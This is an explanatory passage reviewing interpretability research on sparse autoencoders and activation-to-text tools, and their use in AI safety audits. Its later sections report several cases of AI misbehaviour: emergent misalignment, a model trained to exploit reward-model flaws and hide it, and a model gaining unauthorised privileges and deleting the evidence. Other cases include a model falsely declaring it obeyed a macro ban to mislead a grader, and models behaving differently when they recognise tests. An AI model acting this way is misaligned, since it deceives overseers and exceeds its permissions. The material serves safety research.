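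The better reason to reject such a dictionary is its size, which these figures leave out. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore the dictionary's size because it is sent only once, while the number of bits for the activations grows with the data. That is reasonable for 25,000 entries. At 5,376 bits each, they take about 134 million bits, which is less than half a bit per token in a collection of 300 million tokens. But if we made a separate entry for each of those 300 million activations, naming one would take only 28 bits, so by the formula alone this useless dictionary would easily beat the sparse autoencoder. Once we count the 5,376 bits for each entry, it takes more bits than sending the raw activations.

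### Pen strokes

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained sparse autoencoders of many sizes directly on the images and compared those that rebuilt new images equally well. They rounded the feature strengths to about 5 bits, which barely affected the error, and calculated how many bits each code needed.

The shortest code came from a dictionary of intermediate width and sparsity, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The widest and sparsest dictionaries contained features that looked like whole digits from the training set, and their codes were long because specifying which feature was active took many bits. The narrowest dictionaries contained small fragments and dots, so describing each image took many features, which also made the code long.

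People write digits in strokes, so strokes are the features most people would have hoped to find. The result suggests that description length can find a useful level of detail without labels. The evidence is modest, though, because it comes from one simple set of images and the researchers judged by eye what the features looked like. The best dictionary also depends on how much error one allows.

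### When two features become three

As dictionaries grow, several narrower features often replace a broad one, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Some splits reveal a distinction that the smaller dictionary missed, but others seem to waste space, as when a sparse autoencoder learned dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

Ayonrinde and colleagues explain with a simple model when a split is worthwhile. Suppose that A and B are each present 10% of the time. A dictionary can list A and B, and use both when both are present. Or it can list three features that never occur together: A without B, B without A, and the combination. If a feature is simply present or absent, sending it takes an average of

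H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is how often it is present. The unsplit dictionary costs 2 × H(0.1). The split one costs 2 × H(0.1 − q) + H(q), where q is how often A and B occur together.

| | A and B independent (together 1% of the time) | A and B together 8% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cost without splitting | 0.938 bits | 0.938 bits |
| Cost with splitting | 0.954 bits | 0.685 bits |
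| Average active features without splitting | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average active features with splitting | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Splitting reduces the number of active features in both cases, so a method that rewards only sparsity will always split. A method that minimises description length will split only if A and B occur together more than about 2.5% of the time.

Even then, the combination may not be a meaningful unit. In the 8% case, we could keep two features, send A first, and then send B using a probability that depends on A. This would take 0.680 bits, slightly less than the split dictionary. Like "what's that" in Goldwater's work on speech, the combined feature mainly makes up for a code that cannot record the correlation. If A stood for medical questions and B for worried users, a feature for worried medical questions might seem to be a new concept when it only reflected the correlation between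 the two.

Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest codes that use some of these relations. For example, "bird" can be active only when "animal" is, so we can leave "bird" out of the code whenever "animal" is inactive. The saving can be very small. If 10% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, the nested code takes 0.569 bits per token, while separate features for birds and other animals take 0.573.

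### Short codes and readable ones

A compressed file is shorter than the text it stores, but nobody can read it, because the meaning of each part depends on the rest. The shortest code for a model's activations could have the same defect. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, *independent additivity*. If e is the explanation of a set of features, then

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

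In other words, someone who understands each feature separately should understand them together, much as someone who knows "big", "blue" and "ball" understands "big blue ball". Without this property, a reader of a dictionary with 25,000 features might have to consider more than 300 million pairs.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder meets the requirement for the activation itself, since it rebuilds the activation by adding directions. But the later layers do more than add, so two features may together have an effect that neither has alone. An overseer who understands each feature could therefore still be surprised by what the model does.

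Independent additivity also doesn't make any single feature recognisable. A direction that people have no word for can satisfy it as well as "blue" does. This helps in a search for unnamed concepts because the criterion doesn't exclude them, but researchers still have to interpret the features.

### What a rare feature costs

Leaving out the bits needed to describe the dictionary has little effect on the average description length per token, but it can make a rare feature seem to shorten the total description when it actually lengthens it. A new GPT-2 feature adds 768 numbers to the dictionary, which take 5,376 bits at 7 bits each. If the feature saves 20 bits whenever it is active, which is roughly the saving from naming one feature instead of two, it must be active about 269 times (5,376 / 20) before it shortens the total description.

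These numbers are only an illustration, and how much they matter depends on the amount of data. In 300 million tokens, a feature that is active once in a million tokens has 300 uses, which is just enough. In 100,000 tokens from suspicious conversations, a feature would have to be active about once in 370 tokens. If researchers can collect more text of the same kind, any feature that saves bits when it is used will eventually save more bits than it takes to describe. The threshold therefore matters most where examples are scarce and hard to collect, as examples of dangerous behaviour often are.

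Standard sparse autoencoders don't minimise this total, and their training doesn't penalise extra dictionary entries. They also neglect rare features, because a feature active once in a million tokens contributes almost nothing to the average error. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. About 20 were active at a time, and some were thousands of times more common than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder with the right number of features each captured about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

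The features in this test were independent of each other, unlike those in a real model, and Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic test to be harder. A method can therefore reconstruct the data well and still miss most of the dictionary.

Description length also doesn't measure harm. If a model tries to deceive its users in one conversation in a million, a code that leaves out the deception will be hardly any longer than one that includes it. Researchers could correct for this by training the dictionary on text where such cases are common, or by giving more weight to errors on them. But both methods require some idea of which cases are dangerous, and researchers may not have one if the danger is still unnamed.

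A rare feature that does enter the dictionary is easy to misdescribe. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine one that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, on about one token in 10,000. If researchers test a description of it on 100 randomly chosen tokens, the feature has a 99% chance of being inactive on all of them. A description that mentioned only Socrates would then pass, and so would almost any other description of something rare. Using equal numbers of active and inactive examples partly solves this problem if the active ones include both meanings.

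Zhang and Wang studied hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features contributing most to the activations were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. An average score over all features can hide this, because it gives a rarely active feature the same weight as one that dominates the activations.

### Blocks instead of single directions

A dictionary can also be inefficient because single directions are the wrong kind of entry. A sparse autoencoder can cover a circle, such as the one formed by the days of the week, only in pieces. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single directions with *blocks*, which are groups of b directions that become active together. A block can therefore represent a whole circle or another low-dimensional shape. The block's overall strength shows whether the concept is present, and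 the position within the block shows which variety of the concept it is.

They calculate the description length of an activation as

log₂ C(G, k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D) / N

The first term is the description length for specifying which k of the G blocks are active, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose them. L(z) is the description length for the positions inside those blocks, and L(r) is the length for correcting what the blocks leave unexplained. L(D) is the description length of the dictionary, spread over N tokens (or image patches, in an image model).

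Blocks save the most bits on the first term. Choosing 16 blocks from 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing the same 48 directions individually from 24,576 would take about 497 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error to correct, but positions within them take more bits to record.

Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries of three designs on activations from DINOv3, an image model, with blocks of 1 to 32 dimensions. They allowed an error of 20% of the variation in the activations, because that much distortion hardly affected image classification or object outlining. Blocks of 2 to 4 dimensions gave the shortest description in the design whose directions are at right angles within each block. In a design without that restriction, the best size was 1 to 3, so single directions were sometimes good enough. The differences near the minimum were small, and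 Fel and colleagues were more confident that blocks help in general than that any exact size is best. In a separate measurement, 16-dimensional blocks used only about three dimensions on average.

The method changed the interpretation of a well-known result. InceptionV1, an older image model, has a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. A sparse autoencoder had similarly divided the angles among many features, but this method covered them all with a single block. The family may therefore be one unit, with each angle represented by a position inside it.

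The researchers also found one block in DINOv3 that tracked the brightness of a scene and another that tracked the amount of cast shadow. Both responded the same way to twelve different objects as a simulated sun moved around them. However, the researchers found these blocks by searching for ones that varied with the lighting, so they already had the concept in mind. Fel and colleagues also doubt that blocks will suit language without changes, since its structure unfolds over time.

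### Whether one dictionary is the right one

A dictionary that gives a short description of a model's activations may not contain the units the model computes with. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units *canonical* if it is the only such set, leaves nothing out, and contains no unit that can be divided into smaller ones. They tested the last two properties, mainly on GPT-2.

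To test whether smaller dictionaries leave things out, they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature supplies missing information. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which is now counted twice. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a 768-feature dictionary, and adding such features tended to improve the reconstruction. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The other features mostly represented information already in the smaller dictionary, sometimes by splitting one of its features or combining several.

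To find out whether features have parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the dictionary of the first, to reconstruct each of its 49,152 feature directions from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. A feature for Albert Einstein combined directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. They then gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to identify the feature from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time over 1,000 features, compared with 20% for random guessing.

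The parts captured only about 55% of the variation among the feature directions, so the Einstein feature may contain something that the list leaves out. The study also covered only two language models and did not include very large dictionaries. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that a sparse autoencoder of the right size would list a model's basic concepts. A dictionary whose entries consist of other entries, like de Marcken's for speech, may be a better guide to those concepts than a flat list.

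Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task. Description length can make that choice more systematic, but the result isn't canonical because it changes with the permitted error and the text used.

### Different seeds, different features

Two dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity, once comparing the directions that detect features and once comparing the directions that rebuild activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7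 in each comparison.

For Pythia-160M, a small language model, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of a typical dictionary's features appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap somewhat.

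Some of the unshared features had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. If the feature reflects something in the model, then the dictionary from the other training run lacks a real feature. Anyone who trains only one dictionary is therefore likely to miss some interpretable features and has no way to tell which.

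The amount of disagreement depends on the type of sparse autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older type, which penalises the total strength of the features, than with the now common type, which keeps a fixed number of features active. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found the same, but the older type rebuilt the activations less accurately.

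Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. (Their criterion was looser than Paulo and Belrose's, so the figures are not directly comparable.) The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and more often responded to the surface of the text, such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower frequency.

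The individual directions of the unstable features differed between runs, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space each time, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in all directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Sparse autoencoders recovered the 80 reliably, but the features they found in the plane changed from run to run.

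This explanation fits with the work on blocks, because a block represents the whole region as one unit and doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature. Even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the features were still unstable.

The small effect of unstable features is only partly reassuring, because the researchers averaged it over ordinary text, where a feature that matters in a few dangerous conversations would barely change the result. An unstable feature could reflect an arbitrary choice of axis or a rare concept that most runs missed. To tell these apart, researchers could check whether the other runs represent the same activations with different features or leave them unexplained.

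### A network that has learned nothing

A more basic check is to apply the method to a network that has no learned concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In others, they randomized everything except the trained token embeddings, or used the model as it was before training. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version, had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and tested how well the descriptions predicted which tokens activated the features.

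In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The method can fail, since the descriptions did little better than guesswork when the researchers fed the model fresh random noise in place of each token. The random networks probably scored well because text already has a structure that suits sparse autoencoders. Each word is rare and distinct from other words, and a random network can pass this information along without learning anything. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, but it isn't evidence of anything the model learned in training.

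Heap and colleagues did find that features in random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The gap in description scores between trained and random networks was also larger for the smallest models, and earlier researchers had found that such scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score is not evidence that sparse autoencoders have learned something from trained models, but they don't claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from them.

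Stability across seeds seems to be a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the descriptions could still score highly. A feature that recurs across seeds and has no counterpart in a random network is more likely to reflect something the model learned, so both checks are useful when looking for unnamed concepts.

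Korznikov and colleagues randomised the sparse autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, the directions in the dictionary could move only slightly from their random starting points. In others, either the directions or the weights that detect features stayed fixed at random values. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the best of these versions nearly matched normal training. Descriptions of their features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries, and single features predicted known concepts with an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72.

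They also did as well in an intervention test, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. This test replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model places Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. A high score was meant to show that the features correspond to separate facts in the model. But the features to swap are selected by training on examples, and with more than 70,000 to choose from, this training can apparently find a useful set even among nearly arbitrary directions.

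"Nearly arbitrary" needs some qualification, because the directions that could move still had a lot of room to learn. They had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting points, which leaves 36% of their squared length free to change. When the directions could not move at all, the dictionary captured only 58% of the variation, compared with 85% after normal training, and the intervention score fell to about 0.6. Normal training therefore achieves something that the usual tests measure poorly. An intervention is convincing evidence for a particular feature only if a random direction, chosen with the same care, does much worse.

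### Compressing the parameters

A dictionary of activations reflects patterns in the text as well as in the model, which is one reason a random network can produce sensible features. Some researchers have tried to find units in the model's parameters instead. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues write a network's weights as a sum of components, chosen so that each input needs only a few of them and each one is as simple as possible. They aim for the shortest description of the mechanisms the network uses on each input.

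*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey, describes a method that needs less computation. It estimates which components an input needs, switches off the others to random degrees, and trains the components so that the network's output stays the same. Both papers tested their methods on small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. Because the components are pieces of the network itself, it is easier to show that the network uses them than to show that it uses features from a separate dictionary. But several ways of dividing the same weights may have almost equally short descriptions, so researchers would need to compare results from different seeds here too.

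## Unexpected features found in safety investigations

A sparse autoencoder for a large language model can have millions of features, and nothing in its training indicates which of them matter for safety. Researchers can't study them all, so they usually start from a behaviour that worries them and look for features that change with it. This method can find a concept that has no name yet, but only if researchers already know about the behaviour.

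### From two million features to ten

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised set of examples. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

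People would describe the training as "bad advice about cars" and the result as something like "generally evil", and neither description explains how one leads to the other. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had a concept that connected them. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer and compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning, a method they call *model diffing*. For each feature i they calculated

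Δᵢ = āᵢ(after fine-tuning) − āᵢ(before fine-tuning)

where āᵢ is the feature's average activation over 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They averaged this difference over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases.

The researchers steered the original GPT-4o along each of the 1,000 features to separate those that cause the misbehaviour from those that merely accompany it. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment. Steering misaligned models in the opposite direction along these features made them less misaligned.

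Each feature's number is its rank by increase. Steering was necessary because this rank did not reliably indicate which features controlled misalignment. Number 10 controlled it most strongly, and none of the nine features ranked above it made the final list, while number 573 did. The features also led to different kinds of harm. Steering along number 10 made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas steering along number 31 did produce factual errors.

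Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen the characters who give such advice, along with their other habits. Some independent support comes from models that wrote out their reasoning. After training on bad answers, they sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or similar persona.

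Ranking features by how much fine-tuning strengthens them misses the features it weakens. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of change in four openly available models. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas that people use to get around a model's rules. It weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature raised misalignment in an aligned model to as much as 62%, and could return a misaligned model almost to its original rate of misalignment. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origins of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

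Wang and colleagues found their features by looking at models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a persona direction before any misaligned fine-tuning, so the direction cannot be a by-product of that training. The study also compares the direction's effects with those of matched random directions. Korznikov's results with nearly random dictionaries show why this control matters.

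### How a feature gets its description

Wang and colleagues named the ten features by reading the web texts and chat conversations in which each one was most active, with help from o3, an OpenAI model that wrote candidate descriptions. They called number 10 the "toxic persona" feature because it responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters and, in chats, to prompts that asked the model to play a character without rules. They also listed the vocabulary items that best matched its direction, but this list would have been a poor basis for a name by itself, since it began with "/car" and "allot", followed by "killing" and "attackers".

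Six of the other features involved sarcasm or related styles, such as scathing reviews and deliberately terrible advice. Like "the user is Russian", sarcasm is easy to name, but hardly anyone investigating malicious answers would have thought to look for it. Features 401 and 573 are described as "miscellaneous fiction" and "first-person narrative", which doesn't explain why steering along them would make a model malicious. The evidence that these two features affect behaviour is much stronger than the explanation of what they represent.

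This procedure must be automated to cover millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source system that uses language models to write descriptions and score them. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) explains a basic version. One model reads texts in which a feature is strongly active alongside texts in which it is not, and describes what distinguishes the active ones. A model then reads other texts and marks where the described concept occurs. The score is the agreement between these marks and the feature's actual activity.

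The score depends on which texts the model marks. Suppose a feature responds to angry restaurant reviews. The description "complaints" is too broad, but it would easily separate the feature's strongest examples from random web pages. "Complaints about rude waiters" might fit the strongest examples but miss weaker ones about cold food. Researchers can also test a description by having a language model write texts that contain the concept and checking whether the feature becomes active. Peng and colleagues note that this doesn't settle how specific a description should be either.

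A description can also score well at predicting a feature's activity by naming something that merely tends to occur with what the feature represents, as Šekrst and Geld point out. If every angry review in the test collection came from the same website, "text from that website" would score well as a description of a feature for angry reviews until somebody tested the description on reviews from other sites.

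### Looking for misbehaviour without an example of it

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search was relatively easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it with a fixed set of prompts, and had an automatic grader to detect it. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the features behind the misbehaviour were likely to be among those that changed most.

To see how much they could find without these advantages, the researchers set aside the 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their activity increased on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A person can read 100 descriptions, but would probably notice "toxic persona" and overlook "miscellaneous fiction". The researchers also don't know how to do the steering step without a known behaviour, because they would have nothing to measure.

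Once found, a feature can reveal problems that the original test misses. When 5% of the fine-tuning answers were bad, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment became visible only when 25% of the answers were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0%, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

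The feature's activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The researchers had selected the feature using some of the same models, which weakens this evidence. The early warnings are more convincing because they concern models that had passed the misalignment test.

### A model with a planted objective

In a stricter exercise, the investigators don't know what the misbehaviour is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. The aim was to get high scores from the *reward model*, a program that rates a language model's answers during training in place of a human judge.

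The model acquired this aim in two stages. Researchers first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 flaws said to be shared by all reward models, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and disliking answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide this. They used the other five to test whether it had learned a general aim or just 47 separate habits, and it exploited those five too.

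Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered its aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not discover it. Access clearly helped, but the comparison can't show how much of the three teams' success came from the model's activations and how much from the training documents.

Later experiments used AI agents as investigators and varied whether the sparse autoencoder's training text included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that the agents succeeded when it did and failed when it did not. The sparse autoencoder may therefore have served mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text. That can be useful when there is too much text to read, but it doesn't uncover a concept that a reader could not have found in the documents.

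Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their own version with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder, their tool for putting activations into English, on ordinary text only. An agent succeeded only if it established that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models, rather than just listing the habits.

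The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help agents, whether or not they could search the training data. For example, it had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to the other habits. The natural language autoencoder helped agents find that idea even when they could not search the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known biases of reward models. These agents did not find significantly more habits, but they explained the ones they found better.

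This success depends partly on how the tool was built. A natural language autoencoder starts as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. The same would be true in a real audit, and it means the tool is not fully independent of the model it describes. The layer also mattered, since the output of a version trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

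Sometimes a text search was enough. Agents that could search only the original training text often looked up "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

### Translating activations into English

The part of a natural language autoencoder that writes the description is the *verbaliser*, and the part that rebuilds the activation from it is the *reconstructor*. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, the verbaliser learns by trial and error from the reward

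−‖h − ĥ‖²

so it does better when its text lets the reconstructor come closer to the original. Nothing in this formula requires readable English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries that Claude has written of the text leading up to each activation. After that, they penalise the verbaliser for straying from this style. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstructions continued to improve.

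The two parts could in principle develop a private code that looks like ordinary English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, changed the order of their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

That meaning can still be false. One description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

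A reader can check a description's claims about the text against the text itself, but has no similar record for checking its claims about the model's internal processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test in other ways. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result, and an analysis of the model's features supported this.

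In another experiment, a user asked for a random odd number, but the instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations and rebuilt activations from both versions. When they steered the model along the difference between the two, it chose odd numbers more often than when they steered it along a random direction. This shows that the information in the description affects the choice. Šekrst and Geld object that this information need not be a belief, and they make the same objection about models that recognise tests.

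*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested these autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, on tasks with known answers, using the small language model Qwen3-8B. In one task, Qwen judged the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The activations evidently contained information that Qwen failed to use when asked directly. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so these questions would not test the autoencoders on a model that strong.

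A harder task was to determine why a model had made a mistake. The prompt gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. Removing the mark showed whether it had caused Qwen's mistake, and a judge tried to work this out from a description of the activation. The judge's scores improved early in training and then levelled off, and none of the researchers' improvements to the tool raised them further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better descriptions of activations could not show why a model made a mistake, which is one of the main questions in an investigation.

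Their most troubling result is that after the first 100 rounds of training, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and the method used to solve a mathematics problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving. This supports Šekrst and Geld's argument that a text can become better at identifying an activation without becoming a better explanation of it. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate, but when Bazzani and Mossing did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

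Other tools translate activations into words. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open questions about an activation, so an investigator can ask about something specific. But the question can suggest an answer. Rewording a question could change the scores of a similar tool built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues by about ten percentage points. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It reads out words for concepts represented in a model's middle layers and filters out spurious ones.

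All of these tools produce existing words, which is a disadvantage when searching for unnamed concepts. A verbaliser might describe such a concept at length, but it might also use the nearest familiar phrase, which would read just as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to put some information into words. They mention that a model with an implanted *backdoor*, a hidden trigger for certain behaviour, may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

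### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering new concepts than for working with known ones. The title of the later ICML version, *Position*, no longer advises against the second use, but the argument is the same.

Sparse autoencoders performed poorly in two large evaluations. The first had 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Probes that used the autoencoders' features did no better than probes that used the model's activations directly, even when labelled examples were scarce or partly wrong. The second covered 500 concepts, and four simpler methods detected them more accurately than sparse autoencoders did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than steering along a feature at making a model write about a particular concept. In response, Google DeepMind's interpretability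 team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

A sparse autoencoder only approximates an activation, so its features can't contain information about a concept that the activation lacks. But it does provide a list of candidate concepts that no one had to specify. In one project, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on news headlines, selected the features that best predicted how much attention a headline received, and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than asking a language model for ideas or using older methods of text analysis. In another project, researchers found that a model adding 36 and 59 used one feature for adding a number near 40 to a number near 50 and another for answers ending in 5, which few people would have guessed in advance.

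Unreliable features can also be useful for discovery. A feature that misses half of the headlines about protests is a bad detector, but it can still lead researchers to suspect that protests matter. They can then check this with a better method. For instance, after finding the toxic persona feature, a safety team could collect examples and train an ordinary probe on them.

Peng and colleagues' distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the evidence, but the two kinds of task are scored differently. Researchers can count every miss when they test for a known concept, but when they search for unknown ones they usually count only what they found, because nobody has a list of what was there. Korznikov's artificial data had such a list, and most methods recovered less than a tenth of it. The audit of the planted objective also had a known answer, and the sparse autoencoder failed at the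 kind of discovery Peng and colleagues recommend it for. Wang and colleagues, however, report that a sparse autoencoder led them to the persona features faster than simpler methods would have.

Peng and colleagues also use "unknown" in a weak sense. They define a concept by a description in ordinary language, so the unknown concepts in their examples are ones researchers had not thought of but could name immediately. Protests and sums ending in 5 are both of this kind.

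### A model designed around its concepts

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the company's own language model, which has concepts built into its design. The model's internal representation has three parts: about 33,000 concepts that the company taught it with labels, about 100,000 that it learned without labels, and a remainder for whatever fits neither group. Because the model computes with these concepts directly, researchers don't have to choose among the many dictionaries that a sparse autoencoder might produce.

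The company named each discovered concept by looking at the vocabulary items that the concept weighted most heavily. Many concepts had an obvious theme, such as British spellings, typing errors, numbers written as words, corrupted characters, or "you" in six languages. Most discovered concepts scored about 0.20 to 0.30 on a measure of coherence calculated from the model's representations, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the taught ones. A language model given the top words and labels rated both groups about equally crisp, mostly 7 or 8 out of 10.

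These concepts were easy to name, but the company had trained the model to make its concepts interpretable. The naming method also favours concepts that show up in particular words. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature responded to long stretches of text, and its word list was partly meaningless. A similar concept in Steerling-8B might look like noise and get a low score. The ratings measure how sensible a word list looks, not how well a label predicts when the concept is active or what it does. Anything that neither the labels nor the discovered concepts captured would be in the remainder, which the company's account does not explore.

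### What AI developers use now

Developers use activation-to-text tools to investigate models before releasing them. According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers used descriptions of activations during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about how it would be graded, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned grading. An early version of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, gained unauthorised privileges on a computer system, then removed the evidence. In the descriptions of its activations, the removal appeared as an attempt to avoid detection.

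Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a smaller case involving Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. Its written output never mentioned misleading a grader, but descriptions of its activations did. Anyone who read the program could see the false declaration, so the descriptions mainly added a hypothesis about its purpose.

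Some of the most useful results still come from concepts that researchers know in advance. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers steered it away from representations of being tested, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. They could look for this concept directly because they already suspected it. The article also explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems.

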